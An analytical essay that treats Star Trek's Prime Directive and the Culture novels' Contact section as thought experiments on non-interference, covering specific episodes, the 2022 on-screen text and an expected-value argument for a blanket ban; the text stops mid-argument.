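# Star Trek's Prime Directive and the Culture's Contact Section as Thought Experiments About Non-Interference

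## Two fictional doctrines: the Prime Directive and the Culture's Contact section

The Prime Directive is a fictional rule in *Star Trek*, the American television and film franchise that began in 1966. It forbids the crews of exploring starships to interfere with the development of other societies, especially those that have not yet learned to travel between the stars. The Culture is a fictional civilization in a series of novels and stories that the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks published between 1987 and 2012. It is richer and more powerful than nearly all its neighbours, and its Contact section studies weaker societies and often tries to change them. In both cases, "interference" means an act by a stronger party that changes the course of a weaker society, even if the act is well meant or nobody in that society notices it.

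### Starfleet's General Order 1

In *Star Trek*, Earth belongs to the United Federation of Planets, a union of many worlds. The Federation's fleet, Starfleet, explores, carries diplomats and sometimes fights. Its ships travel faster than light by "warp drive", and the writers usually treat a society's own invention of warp drive as the threshold at which Starfleet stops hiding from it.

Most Star Trek series have a captain who runs into the Prime Directive. James Kirk commands the starship Enterprise in the original series. Jean-Luc Picard commands a later Enterprise about a century afterward in *The Next Generation*, and Kathryn Janeway commands the ship in *Voyager*. In the prequels, Jonathan Archer serves as captain before Starfleet has any such rule, and Christopher Pike commands the Enterprise before Kirk.

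Star Trek first mentioned the Prime Directive in "The Return of the Archons", which NBC broadcast on February 9, 1967. In that episode, Captain Kirk argues that the rule does not apply. His crew finds a planet whose people live calmly and obediently under an unseen ruler, Landru, apart from a recurring night of permitted violence. Landru is a computer that a man of the same name programmed 6,000 years earlier to end his people's wars, and it has controlled their minds ever since. When Kirk proposes to destroy it, his first officer, Spock, begins to remind him of "our Prime Directive of non-interference". Kirk interrupts to say that the directive refers to "a living, growing culture". He then persuades the computer to destroy itself and leaves a team of advisers to help rebuild the society.

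Boris Sobelman wrote that script from a story by Gene Roddenberry, the creator of *Star Trek*. But commentators usually credit the directive itself to Gene L. Coon, one of the show's producers, and some read it as a response to the Vietnam War.

For almost 55 years after that, the audience knew the rule only from what characters said about it. The text appeared on screen in "First Con-tact", an episode of the animated series *Star Trek: Prodigy* that Paramount+ released on January 13, 2022 (TrekCore, 2022). A hologram of Janeway introduces the order to a young, untrained crew, who then botch a first meeting with another species. The fan encyclopedia Memory Alpha transcribes the text, which has two sections.

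Section 1 of the Prime Directive governs how Starfleet treats any civilization that has not reached a "commensurate" level of technological or social development. Appendix 1 is supposed to define that level.

- Clause (a) forbids the crew to identify themselves or their mission.
- Clause (b) forbids interference with the planet's social, cultural or technological development.
- Clause (c) forbids any mention of space, other worlds or advanced civilizations.
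- Clause (d) makes an exception. If the society has already met these ideas, section 2 applies instead.

Section 2 governs the crew's conduct toward societies that have reached the required level and those that fall under the section because of clause (d). The crew may not engage with these societies until it has gathered extensive information on their traditions, laws and culture, after which it has two duties.

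- Clause (a) requires a crew in diplomatic relations to stay within the restrictions of the other culture.
- Clause (b) forbids interference with the planet's social development.

Oddly, neither section mentions warp drive; that threshold is in the appendix, which the episode does not show. Clause (d) depends only on whether exposure has happened, regardless of who caused it or whether it was an accident. Section 2 drops the words "cultural" and "technological" from its ban, which suggests that Starfleet may trade machines and ideas with its equals as long as it stays out of their social affairs. Kirk's condition about a living, growing culture is missing. A century before Kirk, Landru's people had seen strangers come down from the sky when the computer pulled an earlier ship out of orbit. Under the 2022 wording, that probably puts them under section 2, and destroying their ruler would clearly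 breach its clause (b).

Aaron Waltke, a writer and producer on *Prodigy*, announced that the episode showed the whole of the Prime Directive for the first time. That overstates what it showed, since the appendix is unseen and a line in *Voyager* gives the order 47 sub-orders. According to Redshirts Always Die's *Star Trek* (2022), a fan-site article on the episode, Waltke and his colleagues took the wording from a tie-in book by David A. Goodman, *Star Trek Federation: The First 150 Years*. The first three clauses are older. *Strange New Worlds 101*, an article by the staff of the franchise's website, quotes a speech from "Bread and Circuses", an episode of the original series, that contains nearly the same three prohibitions. The article also summarizes the directive as a ban on interfering with a culture that is "living and growing", so the franchise's own account of the rule keeps Kirk's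 condition even though the official text lacks it.

A prop made for the film *Star Trek Into Darkness* lists Starfleet's first orders and includes a different version of the Prime Directive. Memory Alpha traces the prop's wording to a role-playing game. This version bases the rule on what it calls the sacred right of each species to live by its own normal cultural evolution. It forbids bringing superior knowledge, strength or technology to a world that cannot handle them wisely. Personnel may not break the directive even to save their lives or their ship, unless they are correcting an earlier violation or an accidental contamination. The *Prodigy* text gives no reason for the rule and does not include this demand for self-sacrifice. Anyone who asks what the Prime Directive requires in a hard case therefore has to say which version they mean.

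The Prime Directive binds Starfleet and the merchant service but not ordinary Federation citizens. Memory Alpha bases this exemption on the *Next Generation* episode "Angel One", in which Starfleet may not forcibly remove citizens who have settled on a planet and disturbed its society.

### The Culture, its Minds and Contact

Banks described the background to his novels in his 1994 essay *A few notes on The Culture*. K. MacLeod posted it on Usenet, the early internet's network of discussion groups, on August 10 that year, with a note above the text saying Banks had requested this.

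In the essay, the Culture is about nine thousand years old. It began when the space-dwelling members of seven or eight humanoid species banded together to stay independent of the states and companies they came from. Most of its some thirty trillion people live on ships or on Orbitals, artificial rings about three million kilometres across, and hardly any live on planets. Machines too simple to be conscious do the necessary work, and nobody needs money.

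The Culture has no laws. It relies on manners, and people who behave offensively stop being invited to parties. A murderer is offered treatment and assigned a "slap-drone", a robot that follows the killer for life to prevent a second murder. Banks argued that such a society would lack a government because ships and habitats in space must supply nearly all their own needs, which makes them hard for a central power to besiege or coerce without destroying them. Within each habitat, however, people depend on one another for air. He summed this up as "socialism within, anarchy without". Unlike Starfleet, the Culture therefore has no high command that could issue a General Order.

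The most powerful members of this society are the Minds, superhuman artificial intelligences that run the ships and most of the Orbitals. A Mind is to its ship roughly what a brain is to a body. The humans on board have no part in running the ship, and Banks describes their status as somewhere between "passengers, pets and parasites". Any citizen, human or machine, can call a vote on any issue, and everyone it affects may take part, but a Mind or some other supervising machine usually carries out the result.

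Other AIs design the Minds, within broad limits. Banks says the designers aim for a wish to live, a wish to experience and understand, and some enjoyment of existence and thought. He does not list concern for humans. He argues only that real AIs might quite possibly agree to further the aims of the civilization that made them. The novels mostly take the Minds' good will toward the Culture's own people for granted.

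Contact is the part of the Culture that finds other civilizations, catalogues and evaluates them and, "if thought prudent", interacts with them. Each of its largest vessels, the General Systems Vehicles, is several kilometres long, carries millions of inhabitants and holds everything the Culture knows. Contact is nevertheless small by the Culture's standards. Banks compares it to an armed service in a peaceful state, which does not typify the country it serves.

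Banks openly says that the Culture's humans need Contact's good works to feel useful, if only vicariously, because they have solved all their own obvious problems and would find a life of pure enjoyment slightly empty. The Minds are motivated mostly by curiosity. Neither motive discredits the work, but helping the weaker society is only part of the reason for it.

Special Circumstances is the branch of Contact that handles covert, manipulative or violent work. The essay mentions it only once, as a section that finds uses for a few people who do not fit into the Culture, but the novels cover it at much greater length. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a bored master of board games is blackmailed into entering the tournament that decides who will rule a brutal empire, and Special Circumstances uses him in a plan to bring that empire down. Banks's characters defend such operations by citing statistics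 on the results of earlier ones.

### A general ban against case-by-case judgement

Because section 1 is a general ban, a captain in orbit around an unfamiliar planet in principle has to find out only whether its people are below the threshold. She does not have to work out whether a vaccine or a warning would do them good in the long run, because the answer would not change what she may do. Contact has to work that out for every society it meets, and then choose between leaving the society alone, opening relations and intervening in secret.

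A ban on interference will sometimes forbid an act that would have done clear good. People usually accept this because they distrust the judgement of the person on the spot, who is far from home, has little information and may be eager to help. Deciding case by case can avoid this problem, but it is only as reliable as whoever is deciding, and the weaker society normally has no say in who that is.

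The difference is less clear in the stories. Starfleet gives its commanders wide discretion over whether and how the directive applies, though a captain who may have broken it must record the reasons and justify them afterwards. Contact, meanwhile, has standing preferences. Banks writes that it aims to help other civilizations develop their own potential as a whole, without draining away their ablest people or turning them into miniature copies of the Culture. It also discourages immigration, which looks too much like colonialism in disguise. The two still differ on the burden of proof, because a Starfleet captain has to justify interfering, while Contact has to justify doing nothing as much as it has to justify acting.

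The two doctrines also restrict different people. Starfleet restricts its officers and leaves private citizens alone. The Culture does nearly the reverse, restricting meddling by private citizens while trusting Contact to intervene. If a citizen takes a private starship to a less advanced planet to become its god or emperor, Contact will follow and is free to do whatever it thinks appropriate to protect the inhabitants. A citizen who renounces the Culture to live elsewhere loses access to its technology, and Contact supervises the move so that the newcomer does not start with too great an advantage.

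### What makes a story a thought experiment

A thought experiment is an invented case that isolates a principle and tests it. The philosopher Philippa Foot published a famous one in the same year as "The Return of the Archons". The driver of a runaway tram can either stay on a track where five men are working or steer onto a track where there is one. Foot leaves out the men's names, the state of the brakes and any chance that someone escapes. Readers who approve of turning the tram learn that they do not think causing a death is always wrong, and they have to look for a more accurate statement of what they believe.

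"The Return of the Archons" can work in the same way. It tests the principle that a stronger society should leave a weaker one alone by presenting a society in which a machine has taken over everybody's will. Someone who sides with Kirk cannot believe in non-interference without qualification, and probably values something that Landru's people had already lost, such as the power to decide their own course. But the episode does not isolate the principle as a philosopher would, because television drama needs danger. The computer is attacking the Enterprise with heat beams, and the ship will crash within twelve hours unless they stop. Kirk is therefore also defending his ship, and a viewer may approve of what he does for that reason alone.

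A further difficulty is that Foot fixes the results of each choice in advance, so readers judge only the choice, while a scriptwriter reveals the result at the end of the hour and can make it whatever the story needs. Varoufakis (2021), in *Star Trek versus Imperialist Doctrine*, discusses "A Taste of Armageddon" (1967), in which two planets fight their war on computers and send the people counted as casualties to real death chambers. Kirk blows the chambers up, gambling that the threat of real war is better than letting the killing go on. Varoufakis observes that in such episodes the screenwriters went to great lengths to show good results arriving despite the violation and not because of it. If he is right, the writers built their judgment of the rule into the plot. Even if he is wrong, a fictional outcome is not evidence that interference works or fails.

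The rule also changes over the course of a long series. Erika Lippoldt, who with Bo Yeon Kim wrote two stories about an early contact case, explained one captain's freedom of action by saying that the directive was then "not so well-defined", or at least less strictly enforced than in Picard's day. The Tor.com article *Star Trek* (2019), which reports her remark, interprets the two writers as showing how General Order 1 developed into the later Prime Directive. This gives a reason within the story for a change that happened because many writers, over several decades, needed the rule to be stricter or looser. Episodes that seem to disagree may therefore be testing different versions of the rule.

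In exchange, a series, unlike a paragraph, can return to the same principle dozens of times in different circumstances, so a viewer can compare a planet facing a natural disaster with one in a civil war, or a secret rescue with an open one. It can also show what happens years after the decision and how the doctrine affects the people who hold it.

The Culture books have the advantage of a single author, and Banks often tells them through outsiders. The first, *Consider Phlebas* (1987), follows a man who has reasons for fighting the Culture, and it presents the opposing side's case in a way that few *Star Trek* episodes do. But Banks told an interviewer in 1996 that he was making it up as he went along, and he decided whether a Mind's forecast came true in his novels.

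## What counts as interference, and who is protected from it

A starship crew can interfere with a planet in at least five ways, and someone who objects to one may accept another.

- Hidden observation is studying a society without its knowledge, from behind a screen or in disguise.
- Open contact is telling people that visitors from other worlds exist.
- Giving knowledge or tools covers medicines, weapons and machines, and also ideas.
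- Changing institutions is altering how a society governs itself, for example by removing its ruler.
- Withholding help is having a remedy that a society needs and keeping it back.

The text of the Prime Directive that *Prodigy* put on screen in 2022 treats these acts very differently.

| Act | Societies below the threshold (section 1) | Societies above it (section 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden observation | No clause mentions it | The crew must gather extensive information before engaging, which in practice often means watching unannounced |
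| Open contact | Clauses (a) and (c) forbid it, unless the society already knows of such things | The crew may make contact after studying the society |
| Giving knowledge or tools | Clause (b) forbids it | The crew apparently may, if this leaves social development alone |
| Changing institutions | Clause (b) forbids it | Clause (b) forbids it |
| Withholding help | No clause mentions it | No clause mentions it |

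Clause (a) of section 1, which bars a crew from identifying itself, seems to imply that crews will sometimes walk among people who do not know who they are. The philosopher Kevin Decker, in *Going Where No One Has Gone Before, Gingerly?*, points out that the prohibitions in "Bread and Circuses" are all negative duties, meaning that they forbid a captain from doing certain things but never require her to act. The 2022 text adds a duty to gather information but no duty to help, so a captain who flies past can't breach it.

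Whether withholding help counts as interference depends on the comparison. If the comparison is with what would have happened had the visitors never come, a crew that keeps a cure to itself has changed nothing. "Symbiosis", a 1988 episode of *The Next Generation*, makes this view hard to maintain. The people of one planet are addicted to a narcotic that a neighbouring planet sells them. The ship's doctor, Beverly Crusher, offers to make a non-addictive substitute, but Picard refuses. He also withholds the parts that would keep the traders' freighters running, knowing that the trade will then collapse. In *Ethics of the Prime Directive*, an episode of the podcast Women at Warp, a host says that Picard is interfering "in the least humane way possible". She is right at least that he is interfering, since he withheld the parts because of the effect this would have on both planets.

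It is also unclear when sharing knowledge counts as interference. The philosopher Janet Stemwedel, the guest on that podcast, asks whether sending one side in a conflict persuasive arguments would be better than sending it guns. Part of the value of a political argument may be that the people with something at stake work it out among themselves. She would probably still send the argument if it could save lives, though she admits she has little more than an intuition for this.

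The Culture's Contact section rules out none of the five acts in advance.

### "Natural" development

Starfleet officers and fans usually say that the Prime Directive protects a society's *natural* development. The on-screen text has no such adjective, but the version on the film prop uses the phrase "normal cultural evolution". *Toward a New 'Prime Directive'* (2012), an article on the interstellar exploration website Centauri Dreams, predicts that real explorers will one day consider this phrase as a principle. Either adjective implies that only some changes in a society are its own, and somebody has to decide which.

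A change could count as natural if no outsider caused it. Landru, the computer in "The Return of the Archons", would pass this test because the planet's own people built it long before anyone from Earth visited. Kirk uses a different test, the health of the society, when he says that the directive protects "a living, growing culture". He judges the society's health himself, although he already wants to intervene.

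Kirk's reasoning in "The Apple" (1967) is similar. The villagers of Gamma Trianguli VI serve a machine called Vaal, which keeps their planet pleasant and their bodies young. They have almost no work to do, and Vaal forbids them to touch one another, since people who don't age don't need children to replace them. Spock and the ship's doctor, Leonard McCoy, argue about whether this is a good life, and Spock warns that acting against Vaal would directly violate the directive. Kirk has the Enterprise fire on it anyway, partly because Vaal is dragging the ship down and has ordered the villagers to kill his landing party. But afterwards he tells the villagers' distraught leader that they can now live normally, though nobody has asked them whether they want to.

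The case against Landru is stronger than the case against Vaal because an underground on Landru's planet already opposed the computer. Its members sheltered Kirk's party and helped him escape. He met no such movement in "The Apple", where the villagers fought for Vaal when it told them to. A lack of dissent proves little where a machine gives all the orders, but a visitor can at least look for dissent, whereas he can accuse almost any society he dislikes of having stopped growing.

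Christopher L. Bennett, who writes *Star Trek* novels, defends Kirk in the reader comments below Ryan Britt's *Discovery's General Order One Is Likely Evolving into the Prime Directive* (2019). As he understands it, the original rule was based on the belief that other peoples know their own needs better than Starfleet does. Starfleet was therefore also obliged to remove outside forces that stopped them from choosing, such as agents of the rival Klingon empire or "ancient computer overlords". Bennett thinks that later officers and writers focused on the wording of the ban and forgot its purpose. His defence is better than Kirk's own because it depends on whether people are free to choose rather than on whether their culture is healthy, although the captain still decides who is free.

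"Among the Lotus Eaters" (2023), an episode of *Strange New Worlds*, stretches the idea much further. On the planet Rigel VII, Pike orders the removal of a radioactive asteroid that has been stunting the local civilization. Spock objects that this violates the directive. Pike answers that they are setting things right, not interfering, and Spock concedes that this is logical. But nobody sent the asteroid, so by the test of origin it is clearly natural. If removing it isn't interference, then neither is curing a plague, which a captain could also say holds a society back. Other Starfleet captains refuse to do such things even to prevent an extinction.

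In the *Voyager* episode "Natural Law" (2001), an energy barrier separates a small pre-industrial people from the spacefaring society on the rest of their planet. Voyager's officers lower it to retrieve two stranded colleagues, and the spacefaring society then wants to move in and civilize the people behind it. Janeway's crew restores the barrier by destroying the device holding it open. So Starfleet removes one condition that had shaped a society and restores another, and its officers regard both acts as consistent with the directive.

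George Dvorsky attacks the standard itself in *Star Trek's 'Prime Directive' is stupid*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He argues that the "natural course" of things is a noble-sounding name for cruel and unconscious processes, and that letting a genetic disorder run its course would be like refusing to treat cystic fibrosis. Stemwedel finds it peculiar to describe the world other people live in as nature rather than culture or civilization. Both objections seem right, and the rule would lose little if it dropped the word "natural". It could protect what a people has chosen, or would defend if asked, without any claim about where its history was heading.

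### Warp drive as the threshold

The usual threshold makes good sense as a forecast of when isolation will end. In the *Next Generation* episode "First Contact" (1991), Picard explains that the Federation introduces itself when a society is about to begin warp travel, preferring this to "a random confrontation in deep space" (TrekCore, *Episode Quotes*). Until then, the distances between stars keep a people apart from everyone else. When Jon Tyktor attacked the Prime Directive in *Interference by Default*, a reader defended the threshold by comparing a people close to warp travel to Pacific islanders who learn to build ocean-going boats and will soon meet others, whatever the others decide. The same reader noted that faster-than-light radio could end the isolation earlier, since a people that discovered it would begin to overhear its neighbours.

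Warp drive is a much worse measure of readiness. Tyktor imagines an intelligent species that can't travel between the stars because of where it lives. The Federation would hide from it no matter how advanced its science or politics became. Another of his readers brings up the Inca, who had no use for wagons because they lived on steep mountains. This reader also suspects that the threshold is based on a single case. In the 1996 film *Star Trek: First Contact*, the Vulcans, Spock's people, land on Earth just after the first human warp flight, and humans may have concluded that this is when a species ought to meet aliens.

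The hosts of the podcast *Women at Warp* recall two *Voyager* episodes, "Prime Factors" and "Dragon's Teeth", in which a more advanced people refuses to share technology with the Starfleet crew, saying the crew is not ready. The refusals shake the crew, though they rest on the same reasoning that Starfleet applies to others. One host concludes that warp drive is an arbitrary threshold, and that a stronger civilization might just as well choose the ability to make a ship invisible.

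People can also come out of isolation without inventing anything. In *The Prime Directive*, Michael Michaud (2015) draws on his career in the US Foreign Service to discuss a tribal people in Peru whose intentions were far from clear as they came into contact with modern society. A technological threshold gives no guidance on how to respond when people below it make contact themselves.

In the *Next Generation* episode, a society passes the technical test but still declines contact. The planet Malcor III is nearly ready for its first warp flight. William Riker, Picard's first officer, is there in disguise when an accident puts him in hospital, and the doctors notice that his body is not Malcorian. Picard has to come forward early, first to the science minister, Mirasta Yale, and then to the planet's leader, Chancellor Durken. He promises that Durken will decide how contact proceeds and that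 the Federation will leave if asked. Durken is wary, and says that conquerors in his world's history often arrived calling themselves friends. His security minister, Krola, fears an invasion so much that he shoots himself with Riker's weapon to make Riker look like a murderer. Durken decides that his people are not mature enough, asks the visitors to leave and agrees to delay the warp programme.

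On Malcor III, then, people had the technical skill for contact before they were ready for it, and the Federation learned this only because Picard was willing to accept a refusal. Consent looks like a better test than engineering, but it can't simply replace the technological threshold, because asking people whether they want contact already reveals that others exist. Starfleet would still need some way to decide whom to ask.

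Durken's refusal is also a doubtful example of self-determination, if that means a society's members choosing its course. He decides for everybody, and the public never learns that it had a choice. Malcor III doesn't go back to how it was, either. Its space programme slows down, and Yale, whose project Durken has cancelled, leaves aboard the Enterprise. Banks's Contact tries to avoid this kind of loss.

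### Secret watchers, secret helpers and open envoys

The Federation had kept disguised observers on Malcor III for years, and Picard did not tell Durken about them at first. Michelle Erica Green's *First Contact* (2009) and Reactor's *First Contact* both report that he kept quiet at the urging of Yale, a Malcorian. A host of Women at Warp misremembers the secrecy as Picard's idea, but is right in the larger complaint that he treats years of surveillance as neutral and thinks its subjects have no business resenting it.

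Stemwedel objects to hidden observation on the grounds of autonomy, by which she means people setting and pursuing their own aims. Respecting autonomy requires leaving people room to do this and not misleading them, and a crew that hides or wears disguises misleads them. She compares Starfleet to American primatologists who tried never to let monkeys see them, because they wanted to know how monkeys live in a natural world without humans. Their Japanese colleagues thought this unnecessary, since the monkeys they studied lived on islands with people and already knew people were there.

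Hiding also has to work every time. In "Who Watches the Watchers" (1989), Federation anthropologists study the Mintakans, a roughly Bronze Age people, from a post in a cliff hidden by a holographic image of rock. When the projector fails, a Mintakan called Liko sees the post, gets an electric shock as he approaches and falls from the cliff. Crusher takes him up to the Enterprise to save his life, then tries to erase his memory, interfering with his mind to protect his society from outside influence. The erasure fails, and Liko goes home remembering a being called "the Picard" who brought him back from death. His neighbours begin to believe in a god. Riker and the ship's counsellor, Deanna Troi, go down disguised as Mintakans to talk them out of it, but the villagers catch Troi and consider killing her to please the Picard.

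Reactor's *Who Watches the Watchers?* finds Picard appalling when he asks Crusher why she did not let Liko die and dismisses her answer that the observers had caused the injury. The criticism is fair. A captain who withholds a cure can usually say that the patient would have been no better off if Starfleet had never come, but Liko would not have fallen without the observers.

According to Memory Alpha's *Who Watches The Watchers*, Dr. Barron, who leads the anthropologists, by this stage wants a missing colleague beamed up at once because he thinks the cultural damage is already done. Picard reminds him of their oath to uphold the directive even at the cost of their lives. Barron then proposes that Picard appear to the Mintakans as the god and give them some sensible guidance. Picard refuses to issue "a set of commandments". The reviewer at Mark Watches (2015) calls this wise, because the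 Mintakans would take anything he said as an order.

Picard tells the truth instead. He brings the village's leader, Nuria, aboard, shows her the planet from space and lets her watch a member of his crew die in the sickbay, whom he cannot save. Liko wants better proof. Picard argues that an all-powerful being could not be hurt (TrekCore, *Who Watches the Watchers*), and he stands in front of Liko's bow. Liko's daughter spoils his aim, so the arrow only wounds Picard, and the sight of his blood shows that he is mortal. The Federation then dismantles the post.

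The 2022 text suits this situation well, since clause (d) would now put the Mintakans under section 2. After the exposure, secrecy protected nobody. Telling the Mintakans the truth removed a false belief that had given one stranger unlimited authority over them, and left them freer to ignore him. It did not return them to where they had been, because they now knew that people live on other worlds.

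Long before the events of "Whistlespeak", a 2024 episode of *Discovery*, a spacefaring species called the Denobulans saved the Halem'nites, a pre-industrial people, by building five towers that make rain and hold off sandstorms. They disguised the towers as mountains to avoid breaking the Prime Directive. Four have failed and the last is failing. The Halem'nites, who have built a religion around the towers, are about to sacrifice a Starfleet officer, Sylvia Tilly, and a local called Ravah to bring rain. Captain Michael Burnham breaks the directive to save them. She also argues that the Halem'nites will eventually die out unless they learn to maintain the tower themselves. Because the Denobulans had kept to the ban on mentioning other worlds, the Halem'nites did not know that the tower was a machine and could not repair it.

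Visitors who are open about who they are can still greatly influence a culture, as in the *Prodigy* episode "All the World's a Stage" (2022). An officer of Kirk's Enterprise crashed among a people who rescued him, and he told them about the Federation and the Prime Directive, and that they were not ready for the Federation or its technology. A century later, they have modelled their whole culture on Starfleet.

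Ursula K. Le Guin's novel *The Left Hand of Darkness* (1969) describes a more careful form of open contact. The Ekumen, a league of worlds, sends one man, Genly Ai, to invite the planet Gethen to join it. The Gethenians have radios and electric vehicles but have never built an aircraft, so the Ekumen does not require a technology like warp drive before it makes contact. Ai tells the rulers he meets who he is and what he wants, and they are free to refuse. He depends on his hosts for food and shelter, and one government puts him in a labour camp. He comes to think that the Ekumen sends its first envoy alone partly because a lone envoy can be changed by a world but cannot change it.

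Even this approach involves secrecy and harm. Ekumen investigators had studied Gethen in secret before Ai arrived, and Estraven, the politician who supports him, loses first his office and then his life because of the mission. Ai changes the course of Gethen's history, but he cannot force anything on his hosts, and he shares many of their risks, whereas Picard could leave Malcor III whenever he liked.

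### Staying at home and staying out

Stemwedel told Women at Warp, as she had argued earlier in *Forbes*, that the easiest way not to violate the Prime Directive would be to stay at home. She reasons that people bear some responsibility for the harm they set in motion, even when they did not intend it or could not have foreseen it. Every voyage makes contact possible, and concealment can fail, as it did when the screen hiding Federation observers from the Mintakans broke down. A fleet that looks for new civilizations under a strict rule against affecting them therefore puts them at risk, largely to satisfy its own curiosity.

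The best reply is that the rule need not prevent every effect on other cultures. Decker reads it as a way for cultures with very different needs to share a universe, and he thinks that, read this way, it works best with exceptions. He asks Starfleet to be conscientious, which means being willing to trace how its actions affect others and to change those actions accordingly. Staying at home would not achieve this, because less scrupulous powers would still travel and societies that invented warp drive would still meet someone. Stemwedel herself ends up near this position, recommending "trading zones", where nobody is on home ground and everyone has to negotiate the customs, along with a lasting duty to listen to requests for help and to explain any refusal.

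I think this answers her objection to exploration as far as open dealings go. But a captain who accepts that some effects are tolerable needs criteria for which ones, and Decker asks what they would be without supplying them. The reply also doesn't cover the anthropologists in the cliff, who can't negotiate with people unaware of their presence.

Tyktor makes the opposite objection, that staying out is itself an exercise of power. The Federation picks one of its own achievements as the standard and hides from everyone who has not matched it. Those who do match it can join, so the members come to resemble one another, while everyone else goes without the Federation's medicine, its knowledge and a voice in its decisions. Tyktor compares this to theories of development that treat Europe's history as the only route to being modern, and says the effect is the same whatever the Federation intends.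 Ben Adams, on the staff of the site that published the essay, adds in a comment that non-interference requires a belief in one's own superiority. He argues that people who thought their culture no better than others would let outsiders take what they liked from it. He calls limiting this flow paternalistic, meaning that it overrides people's choices for their own good.

The reader who defended the warp threshold answers part of this by arguing that contact across a wide technological gap has often destroyed the weaker culture even without cruelty, because newcomers with better tools outcompeted the people already there. Another reader suggests banning slavery, forced conversion and displacement, but allowing contact. Such laws would not prevent the harm that happens without mistreatment. As for the charge that the rule serves the Federation, Varoufakis sees the rule as a deliberate criticism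 of American foreign policy, and notes that Starfleet officers must obey it even if doing so kills them. Such a rule would be an odd way to pursue self-interest, although the crews who risk their lives may not be the people who benefit from the Federation's position.

Tyktor is still right that the stronger party has no neutral option, but keeping out is usually easier to reverse than making contact. A ship that leaves a planet alone can return in a century, if the people survive that long, but it can't make them forget the Federation once they have met it. This argument doesn't help Tyktor's imagined species, which can never build a warp drive and would wait forever without being consulted. His example is an objection to the threshold more than to restraint, and clause (d) would even lift the ban on contact if the species learned of other worlds. But section 1 forbids a crew to tell the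 species about them, so it would have to learn by accident or from somebody else.

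## The arguments for leaving weaker societies alone

Section 1 of the Prime Directive could permanently deny a people help they would have welcomed, so its defenders need to justify it. They usually argue that interference ends badly, that a people should decide its own course, or that the strong can't be trusted to tell other people's good from their own. They often combine these arguments, but each fails under different conditions. If somebody found a safe way to interfere, for example, the argument about bad results would no longer apply, but the one about self-determination still might.

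### Bad results

In "Symbiosis", an episode about the narcotic trade between two planets, Picard argues against interference because of its bad results. The Ornarans, who buy the drug felicium, don't know that they are addicts. Felicium helped wipe out a plague on their planet long ago, and they mistake their withdrawal symptoms for the disease. The Brekkians, who sell it, make nothing else, and they know the truth but keep quiet. After refusing to provide either Crusher's substitute for the drug or the spare parts, Picard tells her that the directive is a philosophy as well as a set of rules. Doux Reviews' *Star Trek Next Generation Symbiosis* (2014) quotes him as saying that whenever humans have interfered with a less developed civilization, even with the best intentions, "the results are invariably disastrous".

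As an argument for a ban, this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Well-meant interference with less developed societies has always ended in disaster.
2. A captain can't pick out in advance the case that will go differently.
3. The disasters are bad enough to outweigh the good that captains give up by staying out.
4. So captains should never interfere.

Picard's claim that interference in less developed societies always ends in disaster is historically false. Foreign experts, money and vaccine helped rid poor countries of smallpox in the 1970s. Picard could reply that governments agreed to that campaign, while a planet unaware of the Federation can't agree to anything the Federation does. But he would then be objecting to the lack of consent, not to the results.

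People also notice failures more easily than successes, because a failed intervention leaves ruins and inquiries while historians can find no trace of an epidemic that never happened. A defender of Picard can answer that the bias may run the other way, since a society destroyed by interference can't complain and the visitors usually write the reports. Both points are reasonable, so nobody should put much trust in the tally. Picard's record also omits the harm that follows when a captain stays out, because that doesn't count as interference. A recap at The Spool describes what he did to Ornara as sentencing a whole society to withdrawal without palliative care.

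"Patterns of Force" (1968) supports the second premise better than the first. John Gill, a historian who taught Kirk at Starfleet Academy, goes to the planet Ekos as a Federation observer, finds a lawless people and decides to organize them. He models their new state on Nazi Germany, which he thinks was the most efficient state in history, but he means to run it benignly. This works until his deputy, Melakon, drugs him, keeps him as a figurehead and turns the state against the Zeons, a peaceful people from the next planet. When Kirk arrives, Melakon is about to begin a "Final Solution" that would kill every Zeon on Ekos and then destroy Zeon itself.

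This episode discredits more than copying the Nazis. Gill built a powerful state but couldn't control who would run it after him, and he would have faced the same problem if he had founded gentler institutions, such as courts. As a historian, he also knew better than almost anybody how the original regime had turned out, and he still believed that his version would be different. If Gill couldn't recognize a dangerous case, an ordinary captain has little reason to trust their own judgment.

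Kirk then interferes as well. A local resistance movement helps him reach Gill, and McCoy revives Gill enough for him to cancel the invasion on air before Melakon shoots him. Two party leaders who secretly belong to the resistance take charge, and one of them thanks Kirk and asks him to leave. So a viewer who judges interference by its outcomes has to consider both the disastrous intervention and the one that stops a genocide.

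Counting fictional outcomes proves little, because the writers chose them. Viewers learned what became of the two planets in "Symbiosis" 34 years later, when another starship visited them in "Trusted Sources", a 2022 episode of the animated comedy *Lower Decks*. According to *Below Deck with Lower Decks* (2022), an article on the franchise's website, the people of Ornara have freed themselves from the drug and rebuilt their civilization, and they want nothing from the Federation. Brekka has lost its only customer and is almost deserted, and a hostile power called the Breen has moved in.

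In the *Lower Decks* episode "Trusted Sources," an Ornaran magistrate tells the visitors that Picard was absolutely right. Darren Mooney points out in The Escapist's *In 'Trusted Sources,' Lower Decks Engages with Its Continuity* that the magistrate says this beside a mural of the anarchy and violence that filled the first ten to fourteen years after Picard's decision. Even if these events were real, they wouldn't vindicate Picard, because his decision should be compared with offering Crusher's non-addictive substitute, which might have brought Ornara to the same place without those years of violence.

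### When a flat ban beats judgement

The case for a ban needs only two claims, that failed interventions do much more harm than successful ones do good, and that captains overestimate their chances of success. It does not require that interference always does harm. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the two claims work together.

Let p be the chance that an intervention helps, b the benefit if it does and h the harm if it fails, with b and h both measured against what would have happened if the ship had stayed away. On average, intervening is worth p·b − (1 − p)·h, and staying away is worth zero. A captain's judgement therefore beats a ban when

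p·b > (1 − p)·h

or, rearranged, when p > h/(b + h).

Suppose that a correct intervention does 1 unit of good and a mistaken one does 5 units of harm. Intervening is then worthwhile on average only if the chance of being right exceeds 5/6, or about 83%. Suppose that captains are right 70% of the time but believe they are right 90% of the time. They calculate that an intervention is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average, so they go ahead. Its actual average value is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8. If the captains obey a ban on intervening, the average rises to zero.

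Captains who knew that they were right only 70% of the time would do no damage here, because they would work out the −0.8 and leave. The damage comes from captains who are 90% confident but right only 70% of the time, and asking them to be surer before they act doesn't correct their overconfidence. If a captain's confidence is always twenty points too high, she has only an 80% chance of being right even when she is completely certain, which is still below the 83% needed.

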